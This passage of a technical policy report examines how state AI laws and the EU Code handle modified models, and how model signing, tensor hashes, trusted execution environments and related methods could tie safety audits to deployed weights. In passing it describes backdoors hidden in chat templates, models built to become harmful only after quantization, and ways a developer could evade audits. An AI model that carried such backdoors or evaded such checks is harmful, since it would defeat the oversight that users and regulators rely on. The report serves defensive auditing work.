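Like OpenAI's framework, the Code calls for an update when the developer has reason to think that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. The European Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's life cycle, so a fine-tuned version normally leads to an updated report rather than a separate one. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for the result as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

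The Code also defines the "similarly safe or safer" category that OpenAI's framework uses. Models in this category need less testing. A model can qualify if it creates no materially different risk scenarios from one the developer has already assessed, scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and has no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk. For derived models, this rule is more useful than the bare phrase "substantially modified" because it specifies what the developer should compare.

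| Point | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26, including later training | Same | Same | Over 10^25, set by the AI Act |
| Trigger for a report | New or substantially modified model deployed | Same | Same | Model placed on the market, or its risk case materially undermined |
| Test for a significant change | Developer's own, explained in its framework | Same | Same, explained "in detail" | Effect on the risk case, with examples |
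| Internal use | Risk summaries to the emergency management agency | Risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries to the new state office | Model Report describes versions in use |
| Unreleased weights | Framework describes their protection | Same | Same | Security measures for most covered models |
| Yearly compliance audit | From 2028 | None | None | None, though outside evaluators test some models |
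| List of versions | Not required | Not required | Not required | Description of versions, sent to the AI Office |

### One model after three changes

Suppose a developer with revenue above $500 million trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. When it first releases the model to the public, it must publish a transparency report under all three state laws. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report if it has signed the Code and offers the model in the EU.

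The developer then fine-tunes the model on 20 billion more tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this adds about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.1% of the original total. The model was already above the threshold, so the additional compute does not change whether the laws apply. Under the state laws, the developer must produce a new report only if the model counts as substantially modified under the developer's own criteria. If those criteria are based on compute, it probably would not count, even if the extra training had removed the model's refusals. Under the Code, the developer would have to update its Model Report if the change materially undermined its case for accepting the risks, which removing refusals could easily do.

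Next, the developer quantizes the fine-tuned model to reduce its running costs. Every weight file gets a new hash, but the training compute stays the same. None of the four texts has a specific rule for quantization. The quantized copy still seems to be a frontier model, because its weights come from the same training. Under the state laws, whether it needs a report again depends on the developer's criteria. The Code would require an update only if quantization materially weakened the case for accepting the risks, for example by making a safeguard less reliable. Otherwise, the developer might only need to add the copy to the description of versions.

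Finally, the developer offers the quantized model to vetted users without the classifiers that screen public requests. The weights have not changed since the previous step. This access doesn't count as deployment under the state laws if the users are evaluators studying the model, but it probably does if they are security companies using it in their daily work. Even then, the developer could argue that no new report is due because it is deploying an existing version under different conditions. The state laws do not specify whether removing a classifier modifies the model. The original report's section on restrictions might not help readers either, because restrictions that exempt vetted users may not be "generally applicable".

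The Code covers this last change best. The developer must describe differences in safeguards between versions, and it would have to update the Model Report if its case for accepting the risks had depended materially on the classifiers. But the Code refers to versions rather than access tiers, so a developer that counted the public and vetted services as one version might leave the difference out, although this would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the description.

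In Illinois, the false-statement rule could still apply. If the developer had told the public that classifiers screened every request, it could not keep saying so after opening the vetted tier.

### Auditors and audit standards

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois was requiring audits before anyone had agreed how to do them. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms were already developing and that large international accounting firms could also do the work. Lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit, and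 moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which the House passed 110-0.

Didech's answer addresses the supply of auditors better than the lack of standards. Two competent firms could examine the same developer and disagree about whether it had "substantially complied", particularly if the developer's framework was vague. Certificate authority audits work partly because browser makers and accountants wrote detailed criteria for them. Illinois refers to generally accepted standards but has not written any for frontier models.

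However, the objection is much weaker for scope. An auditor does not need a theory of AI safety to compare a developer's deployment records with its published reports and list whatever is missing. Lawmakers could have required this part of the audit without waiting for a profession to agree on how to judge catastrophic risk.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 approached the shortage of trusted auditors in other ways. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and would have given developers of certified products some protection from injury lawsuits. The outcome of a lawsuit could then have depended on what the certificate covered. If a model was certified in March, fine-tuned in May and involved in an injury in June, the court would need to know whether the certificate still applied.

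AB 1405 would have set up a state registry where AI auditors enrolled and the public could report their misconduct. The registry could have helped developers find auditors and made careless auditors easier to identify. But it would not have listed the models each auditor had examined, so someone using a particular version would still have needed the audit report to find out whether that version was covered.

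## Signing weight files with OpenSSF Model Signing

None of the three American state laws requires a developer to publish hashes of the model files its reports cover, although free software for making and signing such hashes exists. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard way to sign all of a model's files together. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025.

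OMS is designed mainly for people who download models. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could replace an openly available model with a malicious one, and that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in how models are shared. A developer could also use OMS to specify exactly which weights a safety report covers.

### From a folder of files to a signature

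A large model usually consists of several weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and other parts. OMS signs the whole folder, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The procedure has five steps:

1. The software computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest.
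3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in one small separate file, so the model files stay unchanged.
5. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the procedure on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. The signature passed verification at first, but the check failed after Red Hat deleted the configuration file, even though every weight was intact.

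Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that someone could then combine signed files from different versions, such as new weights with an old tokenizer. The manifest prevents this and also lets a computer hash many files at once. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that the software can compute a root hash, one value that represents the whole manifest. A developer could print that value next to the product name in a system card.

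The result of the check depends on which files in the folder it covers. The software ignores certain files by default, and a user can set it to accept unsigned files. An unsigned file could be harmless documentation or a script that changes how the model runs, so an auditor needs to record the check's settings as well as its result.

The manifest also leaves out anything the developer keeps outside the signed folder, which for a hosted model often includes the system prompt and the classifiers. The developer could add those files to the folder. NVIDIA already uses OMS to sign "agent skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

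### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets developers choose how to manage their keys, and the choice determines whom users have to trust.

If a developer signs with a long-lived key pair, users have to trust that the public key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen the private key. The signature file contains a copy of the public key, but users need to get the key from another source, because an attacker who replaced the model could also replace that copy.

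With a certificate chain, an issuer vouches for the signing key, much as a certificate authority vouches for a website. Users who trust the issuer's root certificate don't need a new public key whenever the developer changes its signing key, but they have to trust the issuer to certify only the right keys. A self-signed certificate has no outside issuer, so it gives users little more assurance than a bare key.

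Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. An employee or an automated training job logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software records the signing in a public log whose entries nobody can remove without detection. This record lets users check the signature after the certificate expires.

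Sigstore's users have to trust the identity provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and the log, and they need to know which identity the developer signs with. The developer has no permanent key to lose, but anyone who takes over the right account or workflow can sign in its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as protection against a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. The log only makes such a release visible, though, and someone still has to notice it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software's documentation, therefore advises developers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity.

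The log could also help an auditor check whether an inventory is complete. It would contain every model the developer signed under an identity, including versions it later withdrew. Unsigned checkpoints would be missing, but if the developer's servers loaded only signed weights, the log would list nearly everything those servers could run. A developer that did not want competitors to see when it signed unreleased models could use a private Sigstore installation and give only the auditor access to the log.

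### Who signs models

The best-documented signer is NVIDIA, which distributes models through the NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, but its guide to secure development practices describes complete coverage as an eventual goal, and Sigstore dates the adoption to July 2025. HiddenLayer reported that Google was working on a prototype.

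No developer seems to have published hashes or signatures for closed weights. CoSAI's paper recommends that all model producers sign their models, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee, but the paper's only case study is NVIDIA. Closed-model developers have less reason to sign publicly because their customers never receive the files. A published hash would still commit the developer to a particular set of files, so an auditor who visited six months later could check whether the weights on the servers were the ones the safety report covered.

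Even with open weights, the signer is not always the developer. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to verify the signature on Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained and NVIDIA redistributes. The user starts with a software package tagged "latest", finds the profile it runs, and looks up the model version for that profile, which is "bf16-tool-calling-fix" in NVIDIA's example. The user then downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the check.

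A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that the weights are the same as Meta's. The tag suggests that NVIDIA fixed how the model uses tools, perhaps by editing a text file without changing the weights, but the signature can't confirm this. To connect the two releases, the user would need a signature from Meta or a direct comparison of the weights.

Users download the certificate from the same NVIDIA service that hosts the catalogue, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users who had saved an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

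*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a typical chain in which one organisation creates a model, another fine-tunes it and a third runs it. Each may have to sign its own work, and the user may have to trust all three.

### How changes to a model affect its hashes

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), has 140 GB of weights. Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models, recommends weight files of about 20 GB, so its developer splits the weights into seven files and signs the folder.

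Later, the developer re-splits the weights into fourteen files of about 10 GB to make downloading easier. The weights stay the same, but each new file's bytes differ from those of every old file, so all the weight files have new hashes. The old signature no longer matches the folder, and the failed check doesn't show why.

Quantizing the model to 4 bits changes the files and also slightly changes billions of weights. The files shrink to about 35 GB, plus a little for scales, which are numbers that convert the 4-bit codes back into approximate weights. With a scale of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.12, −0.31 and 0.48 become the codes 1, −3 and 5, which the software reads back as 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5.

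An adapter changes the model without touching the original files. LoRA, the most popular method, trains a small set of extra weights for the software to combine with the original ones. If W is an original weight matrix, and A and B are two much smaller matrices, the model computes with

W′ = W + BA.

For a matrix W with 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 adds 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the 67 million in W. The original signature remains valid, but the model may now behave very differently and might even stop refusing harmful requests. In its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, C2PA, a group that sets standards for tracing digital files, recommends that developers record the original model as an ingredient of the adapter, because the adapter doesn't work without it.

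A hash of the weights themselves, rather than of the files, would survive re-splitting. Model files store weights in tensors, which are named arrays of numbers such as one layer's weight matrix. For each tensor i, the developer computes

h_i = SHA-256(name_i, number format_i, shape_i, data_i).

It then sorts these hashes by tensor name and hashes the sorted list:

T = SHA-256(h_1, h_2, …, h_n).

Re-splitting moves tensors between files but doesn't change their names, formats, shapes or data, so T stays the same as long as each tensor is complete when the software hashes it. Quantization changes the formats and the data, so T changes. An adapter doesn't change the original T, so a record of the deployed model needs T, a hash of the adapter, and the setting that controls how strongly the adapter applies.

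| Change | File hashes | T | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-splitting the weight files | All weight files change | Same | None |
| Quantizing to 4 bits | All weight files change | Changes | Usually small |
| Adding an adapter | Original files stay the same | Same for the original weights | Can be large |
| Editing the chat template | Only that file changes | Same | Can be large |

T does not cover the chat template, the text that marks where each message in a conversation begins and ends, because the template is not a tensor. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier attacks that attackers can hide a backdoor in a template without changing any weights. T can therefore supplement the manifest but not replace it.

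T can also change when every weight stays the same, because some programs rename tensors or join several into one. A developer that published T would also have to publish its rules for naming and ordering tensors.

The OMS software can hash whole files and parts of files, but not yet tensors, which Sigstore's October 2025 documentation mentions as a possible unit. A developer could still compute T with its own program and save it in a text file in the model folder. The ordinary signature would then cover that file.

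*ZipLLM* (2025) describes a storage system that hashes every tensor to store identical ones only once, even if they come from different models. Such hashes could also help an auditor, because an unlisted checkpoint that shared most of its tensors with a sensitive model would probably be a partly fine-tuned copy. File hashes would miss this because, as *TensorDex* (2026) points out, one changed byte hides everything a file still shares with its earlier version. Neither method would detect a copy in which further training had changed every tensor.

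### Linking a quantized copy to its source

The developer can sign the 4-bit files too, but the new signature won't show which original they came from. Liu and Tsai observe that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy as easily as a faithful one. To check the copy, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. None fully recorded the software environment that produced the quantized files, so none met the standard for an independent check based on recorded information alone. Some files could still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories with unusually good documentation, and the published descriptions were enough for only one. After they added the number format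 of each tensor and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight matched the originals exactly on a common type of processor.

The compiler setting matters because some processors compute a × b + c in one combined step, rounding once, while others round twice. The results differ only slightly, but that can change the scale the software chooses for a block of weights. Turning off the combined step made the results match across the two kinds of computer tested. It had almost no effect on quality, with the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at 10.750 instead of 10.744.

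Some quantization methods also use calibration data, a record of which weights matter most on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed this data from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the published ones exactly. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A developer therefore has to keep the calibration file itself, not just a description of how it made the file.

These experiments used fairly small models and one conversion program. Large developers may quantize on graphics processors, where exact repetition could be harder. But a developer could keep the conversion program, settings and calibration file, and repeat the conversion on the same kind of machine while an auditor watched. Outsiders wouldn't need to reproduce it on their own computers. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the same program on the same machine gave identical files every time.

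Even an exact match does not show that the quantized model is safe. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it, so an honest conversion would still produce the harmful behaviour. A developer that serves the 4-bit model should therefore run its important safety tests on the 4-bit files, even if it can prove where they came from.

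### Custody of signing keys

An inventory needs to list signing keys as well as checkpoints. For developers that use Sigstore, it also needs to list the accounts and automated workflows that can sign.

An inventory entry should specify what each key may approve, because a basic OMS manifest contains paths and hashes but no field for the purpose of the approval. If a developer used one key for everything, its signature on an internal test checkpoint would look the same as its signature on a public release. Separate keys would solve this. NVIDIA already uses a separate root certificate for agent skills, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

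NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter the weights before publication, and a developer that signed only at publication would then be approving the altered files. With both signatures, an auditor could compare the two manifests and ask about any difference.

The OMS software can use a key kept in a hardware security module, but the module doesn't stop an authorised employee from signing the wrong model. The developer could record every use of the key and require two people to approve each release. It could also create the key in front of witnesses, as certificate authorities do in their key ceremonies. OMS does not require any of these precautions.

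Developers also need to replace keys periodically. Users still need the old public key to check old releases, so the inventory should record when each key was in use. Alternatively, the developer can re-sign the old manifests with the new key, without changing the model files.

Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign a malicious model and backdate the signature. Without an independent record of when the developer made each signature, users can't tell genuine signatures from later forgeries. The developer would have to revoke the key, work out from its own records which hashes were genuine, and re-sign those releases. Sigstore's log makes recovery easier because it records the time of each signing.

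Revoking a key protects only people who check signatures and have learned that the key is no longer valid. Most programs that run models don't require a signature, unlike browsers, which refuse websites with revoked certificates. A thief who has copied the 140 GB of weights can therefore keep using them after the key is revoked.

### What a valid signature leaves open

NVIDIA's guide to agent skills states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." The same is true of a model. Suppose a developer tests checkpoint A on 1 March, trains it further, and releases checkpoint B on 10 March with a valid signature. The signature shows only that someone with access to the key approved B's files. If the system card gives only the product name, readers may assume that the test results for A also apply to B.

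The developer could prevent this confusion by putting A's hash next to the test results and signing the document, which would make it the kind of attestation CoSAI describes. Readers could then see that the developer was reporting results for A, not B.

A valid signature does not show that a model is current. NVIDIA's verification command takes a folder, a signature and a certificate, but no version name. If a server delivered an old release with its original signature, the check would succeed even if NVIDIA had since fixed a serious fault. Users need a trustworthy list of current versions to notice the substitution.

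A signature also doesn't show which model a server is running. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that operators still have to set up their own signature checks for model downloads to a server. The paper proposes building the check into KServe, a widely used program for serving models. This would add little time. For files of up to 140 GB, hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate check after the download added up to 53%.

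But the proposed check would run only once, before the model starts. Another program with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards, and restarting only the model server would not trigger a new check. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it, Sharif also notes that Sigstore signs model files but not the answers a model produces. Customers of a hosted model would therefore need another kind of evidence, such as a statement from secure hardware.

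## Attestable Audits and secure hardware

A customer of a hosted model can't hash its weights and has to trust any hash the provider reports. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a chip that can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, which replaces some of that trust with evidence. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge use TEEs to link a model's safety test to the answers its users later receive. Their design gives good evidence that a served model is the tested one, but it can't show that the developer isn't running other models elsewhere.

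### How a chip reports what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the staff who administer it. The chip encrypts the TEE's memory, so the machine's operator can't read the weights or prompts inside. Early TEEs protected a single process and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which gives language models more memory.

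When a TEE starts, the chip computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loads. Typically it hashes the components one after another, and each step includes the previous result:

m_i = H(m_{i−1}, c_i),

where H is the hash function and c_i is the i-th component, such as the firmware or the main program. The final value changes if anyone alters, adds, removes or reorders a component.

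Someone elsewhere can check this measurement through remote attestation, which Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes for public funding agencies. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip puts the nonce and the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware. The verifier then checks that:

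- the signature is valid, and the chip's key has a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer;
- the measurement matches software that the verifier already trusts;
- the nonce is the one the verifier just sent.

Without the nonce, an operator could obtain a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday, and go on showing people Monday's report.

The attestation report also has space for extra data. In *Attestable Audits*, the program inside the TEE creates a new key pair and puts the public key there. Anyone who encrypts a file with that key knows that only this TEE can open it.

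### From the audit to the user's answer

A provider usually doesn't want to give its weights to an auditor, and an auditor doesn't want to show its test questions to a provider that could train on them. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, both sides check which program a trusted execution environment (TEE) is running, then send it their encrypted files.

If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the tests, the provider can first quantize it in another TEE. That TEE hashes the original and the quantized copy, then signs a statement linking the two hashes. An ordinary signature on the copy would not link it to the original.

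For the audit, the provider uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the test code and data. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, so that neither the auditor's code nor the model can interfere with the rest of the program. It then produces one overall result and signs a statement

A = Sign(m, H(M), H(T), R),

where m is the measurement of the program, M is the weights, T is the test code and data, and R is the result. The TEE publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

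Users talk to the model in a new TEE, which downloads the earlier statements from the log. The provider loads the weights, and the program stops if their hash doesn't match the statements. Otherwise, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a signed statement that links the weights, the prompt, the answer and the test result. A user who received a harmful answer could show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the answer came from a model with a passing score.

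The weights are too large to include in the software that the chip measures at the start, so the provider has to transfer them afterwards. The chip measures the program, which then hashes the weights. Verifiers have to trust the program to hash them correctly, so its code needs to be open to inspection.

The paper sets six security goals:

- **Model verifiability:** the signed statement includes hashes of the weights and the code.
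- **Audit verifiability:** the statement ties the result to an approved version of the audit.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights and the audit data both stay secret.
- **Transparency:** anyone can look up the hashes of the program, model and audit, and can rebuild the program from published instructions.
- **Statelessness:** each user's session starts in a fresh TEE with empty memory, so nothing remains of earlier prompts.
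- **Output verifiability:** users can check that an answer came from the audited model.

Because the test is confidential, users can see its hash and the model's score but not the questions, so a score of 95% means little to them unless they trust whoever approved the test. "Attestable Audits" also acknowledges that a user could still try to extract the model by sending it prompts.

### Cost and benchmark results

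Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization), and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on similar servers without a TEE and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S graphics processor (GPU).

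| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger server to provide the same four cores. Most of the extra expense came from running the model on a CPU instead of a GPU. The paper reports that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this ratio matches the four-core server without a TEE ($2.61 against $0.12). The paper's figures for the TEE give a ratio of about 48.

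With 500 questions, the differences in accuracy among the three 4-bit runs could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the TEE changed the model's answers. The GPU version scored higher, which the paper attributes to its greater precision and different context size. On ToxicChat, the TEE version gave 12 toxic answers and the GPU version gave 13.

### What the scheme proves about coverage

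The scheme works best for showing that the served model is the listed one. If Meta had served its LMArena entry this way, each answer would have come with the hash of the experimental weights. It would also catch honest mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues mention mixing up audit results and accidentally deploying the wrong version.

An audit is weaker evidence about the full model if it tested a quantized copy. Attestable Audits lets a provider test a 4-bit copy and serve the full model, treating the copy as a valid approximation. The TEE's statement shows that the copy came from the original, but not that both would get the same score. In the prototype, MMLU accuracy differed by 7.5 points between the 4-bit model in the TEE and the 16-bit model on the GPU, at least partly because of quantization. A dishonest provider might look for a model whose quantized copy passes a safety test that the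 original would fail.

A nonce can show that a report is current, but Schnabl and colleagues leave protection against replayed reports out of their protocols, so a real service would have to add it.

Whether the scheme covers safeguards depends on what runs inside the TEE. If the measured program includes the classifiers and sends every request through them, the report is evidence that they were in use. *Attestable Audits* doesn't describe such a setup, but Bicakci's design for assessing grant applications attests to the scoring rubric and the prompt template as well as the model. An AI developer could similarly publish one measurement for each access tier, so users could tell which safeguards applied to them.

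The scheme does almost nothing to show that the reports cover every model the developer runs. A report proves only what one TEE loaded, so the developer could run the audited model in that TEE and a more dangerous checkpoint on the server next to it without making any report false. The public log, like Sigstore's log of signatures, contains only what someone submitted to it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

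Apple has operated a large service based on attestation, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), since 2024, although its purpose is privacy rather than safety. PCC handles requests too demanding for the models on a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes a log of measurements of all the code that runs on PCC, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. The user's device encrypts requests only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log and refuses to send data to any others, so users don't have to check anything themselves.

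Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant updates are available. Researchers can download each release, check that the log is consistent, and run the software on a Mac with demonstration models, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

These promises concern software. PCC protects the model files from alteration in the same way as the code, but Apple doesn't describe attaching test results to the log. A user can therefore have good evidence that a server runs published software without learning how its model performed on any safety test.

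PCC also makes it difficult to target particular users. A relay operated by another company hides the user's IP address, and the load balancers that assign requests to servers receive nothing that identifies the user. Apple designed this to stop an attacker from steering a particular user's data to a compromised server. In AI auditing, the same technique could make it harder for a developer to give auditors a safer model than it gives other users.

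In June 2026, Apple announced that it would extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs. This brings attestation closer to frontier AI, since Apple's own models use the technology behind Google's Gemini models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The protections were incomplete at the announcement, and Apple planned to add the rest during the test period.

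The extension also partly addresses the completeness problem. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. An auditor could compare such a ledger with the machines in a data centre to check for missing servers, which a ledger of software alone would not reveal. But Apple's ledger covers only PCC machines, and an AI developer with a similar ledger could still run other models on other hardware.

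There is less evidence of such services from the frontier developers themselves. Bicakci describes a confidential inference service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The service runs a language model inside an Intel TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt. That policy is close to a scope list for a single service. The same paper cites an approach to confidential inference published by Anthropic, but the publication doesn't show that any requests to Claude run this way.

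### AFTune, AEX and zero-knowledge proofs

In *Attestable Audits*, the trusted execution environment (TEE) has to hold the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, which avoids this by running the model on ordinary GPUs and using a TEE only for spot checks.

The provider first publishes a hash of the model and divides its layers into blocks. For each request, it records the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends their hashes to the client. The client can later choose a block, and a TEE on the provider's side repeats that block's calculation and compares the results. Once the provider has sent the hashes, it can't change its records without detection, and it doesn't know in advance which blocks the client will choose.

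The checks catch cheating only with some probability. Suppose a provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and a client checked ten at random. The chance of finding at least one bad block would be about

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

Small changes are harder to find. In one of the paper's fine-tuning examples, the provider altered 10% of the model's parameters, and a client who checked half of the blocks had a 50% chance of noticing.

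Recording the data slowed inference by 4 to 15% on the two language models that Jin and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Checking a block took between 6 and 27 seconds. A GPU and a TEE round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to tolerate small errors. With BF16, a 16-bit format, these errors were large enough to hide some deliberate changes, and Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32 bits for checking inference. This is a serious limitation for hosted models, which often use 16 bits or fewer. The experiments used BF16 by default, so the measured slowdown may not include any further slowdown from switching to 32 bits.

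AFTune can check fine-tuning as well as inference, so it could provide evidence of which checkpoint a new version came from. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks expressly requires the company to disclose this.

A much lighter method is to sign every answer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed field to a model's responses, containing hashes of the user's request and the output. If the answer arrives in pieces, the hashes form a chain, so the user can tell if a piece is missing or out of order. A company's gateway that rewrites requests on their way to the model can add a signed receipt for the change.

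AEX needs no special hardware. In the simplest test, verification took about half a millisecond, although Guan ran everything on one computer with a simulated model. The signature proves who vouched for the answer, but not which weights produced it or whether there was a hidden system prompt. Still, if a response named the model's version, the signature would cover the name, so the developer could not later deny making that claim. Guan also suggests combining AEX with a TEE, which would supply the evidence about the software that the signature lacks.

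Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider commits to a set of weights, then computes a proof that those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, but computing it is slow. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take just over five days. The same paper says leading systems require thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference, and Bicakci considers the method a medium-to-long-term prospect for large language models.

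| Method | Whom or what the user has to trust | What it can show | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | The chip maker and the program in the TEE | The answer came from weights with a particular test result | About 48 times the GPU cost in the prototype |
| AFTune | The chip maker and the checking program | The sampled calculations used the published model | 4 to 15% slower inference, plus the checks |
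| AEX | The signer | The signer linked this answer to this request | About 0.5 milliseconds to verify, in a simulation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | The answer came from the committed weights | Up to 15 minutes per token in a 2024 system |

None of the four methods can reveal a model that a developer runs outside it.

### Chip makers, physical attacks, speed and secret code

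Anyone who relies on a TEE has to trust its manufacturer, because if the manufacturer lost control of its root key, it could no longer guarantee that reports came from genuine chips. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the TEE and ran the cloud that hosted it, so no independent company vouched for the hardware. An AI developer that designed its own security chips could end up vouching for the hardware used to audit its own models.

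Schnabl and colleagues reply that a provider can repeat the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers and let users decide which to trust. This makes the result harder to fake but also makes the weights easier to steal, since a flaw in any one TEE could expose them. Apple combines vendors differently on Google Cloud. According to Help Net Security, the components that an attacker could use to extract user data rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a failure at one vendor should not be enough to expose the data.

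Researchers have also published attacks on TEEs, including some that require physical access to the machine. Physical attacks are a greater concern in safety audits than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer may worry about a rogue technician, but a developer under audit may own the whole data centre and have years to work on the hardware. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on TEEs from their analysis. Schnabl and colleagues note that verifiers can reject software versions with known flaws, because the attestation report identifies the version. This works well for flaws that an update can fix, but less well for flaws in the chip itself.

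Apple tries to make physical attacks expensive and easy to notice. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again while an outside observer watches. AI auditors could adopt similar checks, but users would then depend partly on the auditor's account of them.

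The TEE's slowness matters less for audits than for everyday use. At the prototype's prices, an audit that generated a million tokens would cost about $58 instead of $1.20, which is trivial next to an auditor's fee. It would occupy a single TEE for more than six days, compared with 83 minutes on the GPU. But the developer would need to run the audit only once for each version, while a public service would pay the extra cost on every answer.

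Frontier models also need far more memory than the prototype had. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that GPUs with built-in TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times, but noted in 2025 that such a TEE could not span several GPUs. Apple's move to NVIDIA hardware suggests that attestation on GPUs has become practical for a large service. It is unclear whether it is fast enough for the largest models, because coverage of the announcement includes neither speeds nor model sizes. Until that is known, a developer could run its audits in TEEs and use spot checks like AFTune's for ordinary traffic.

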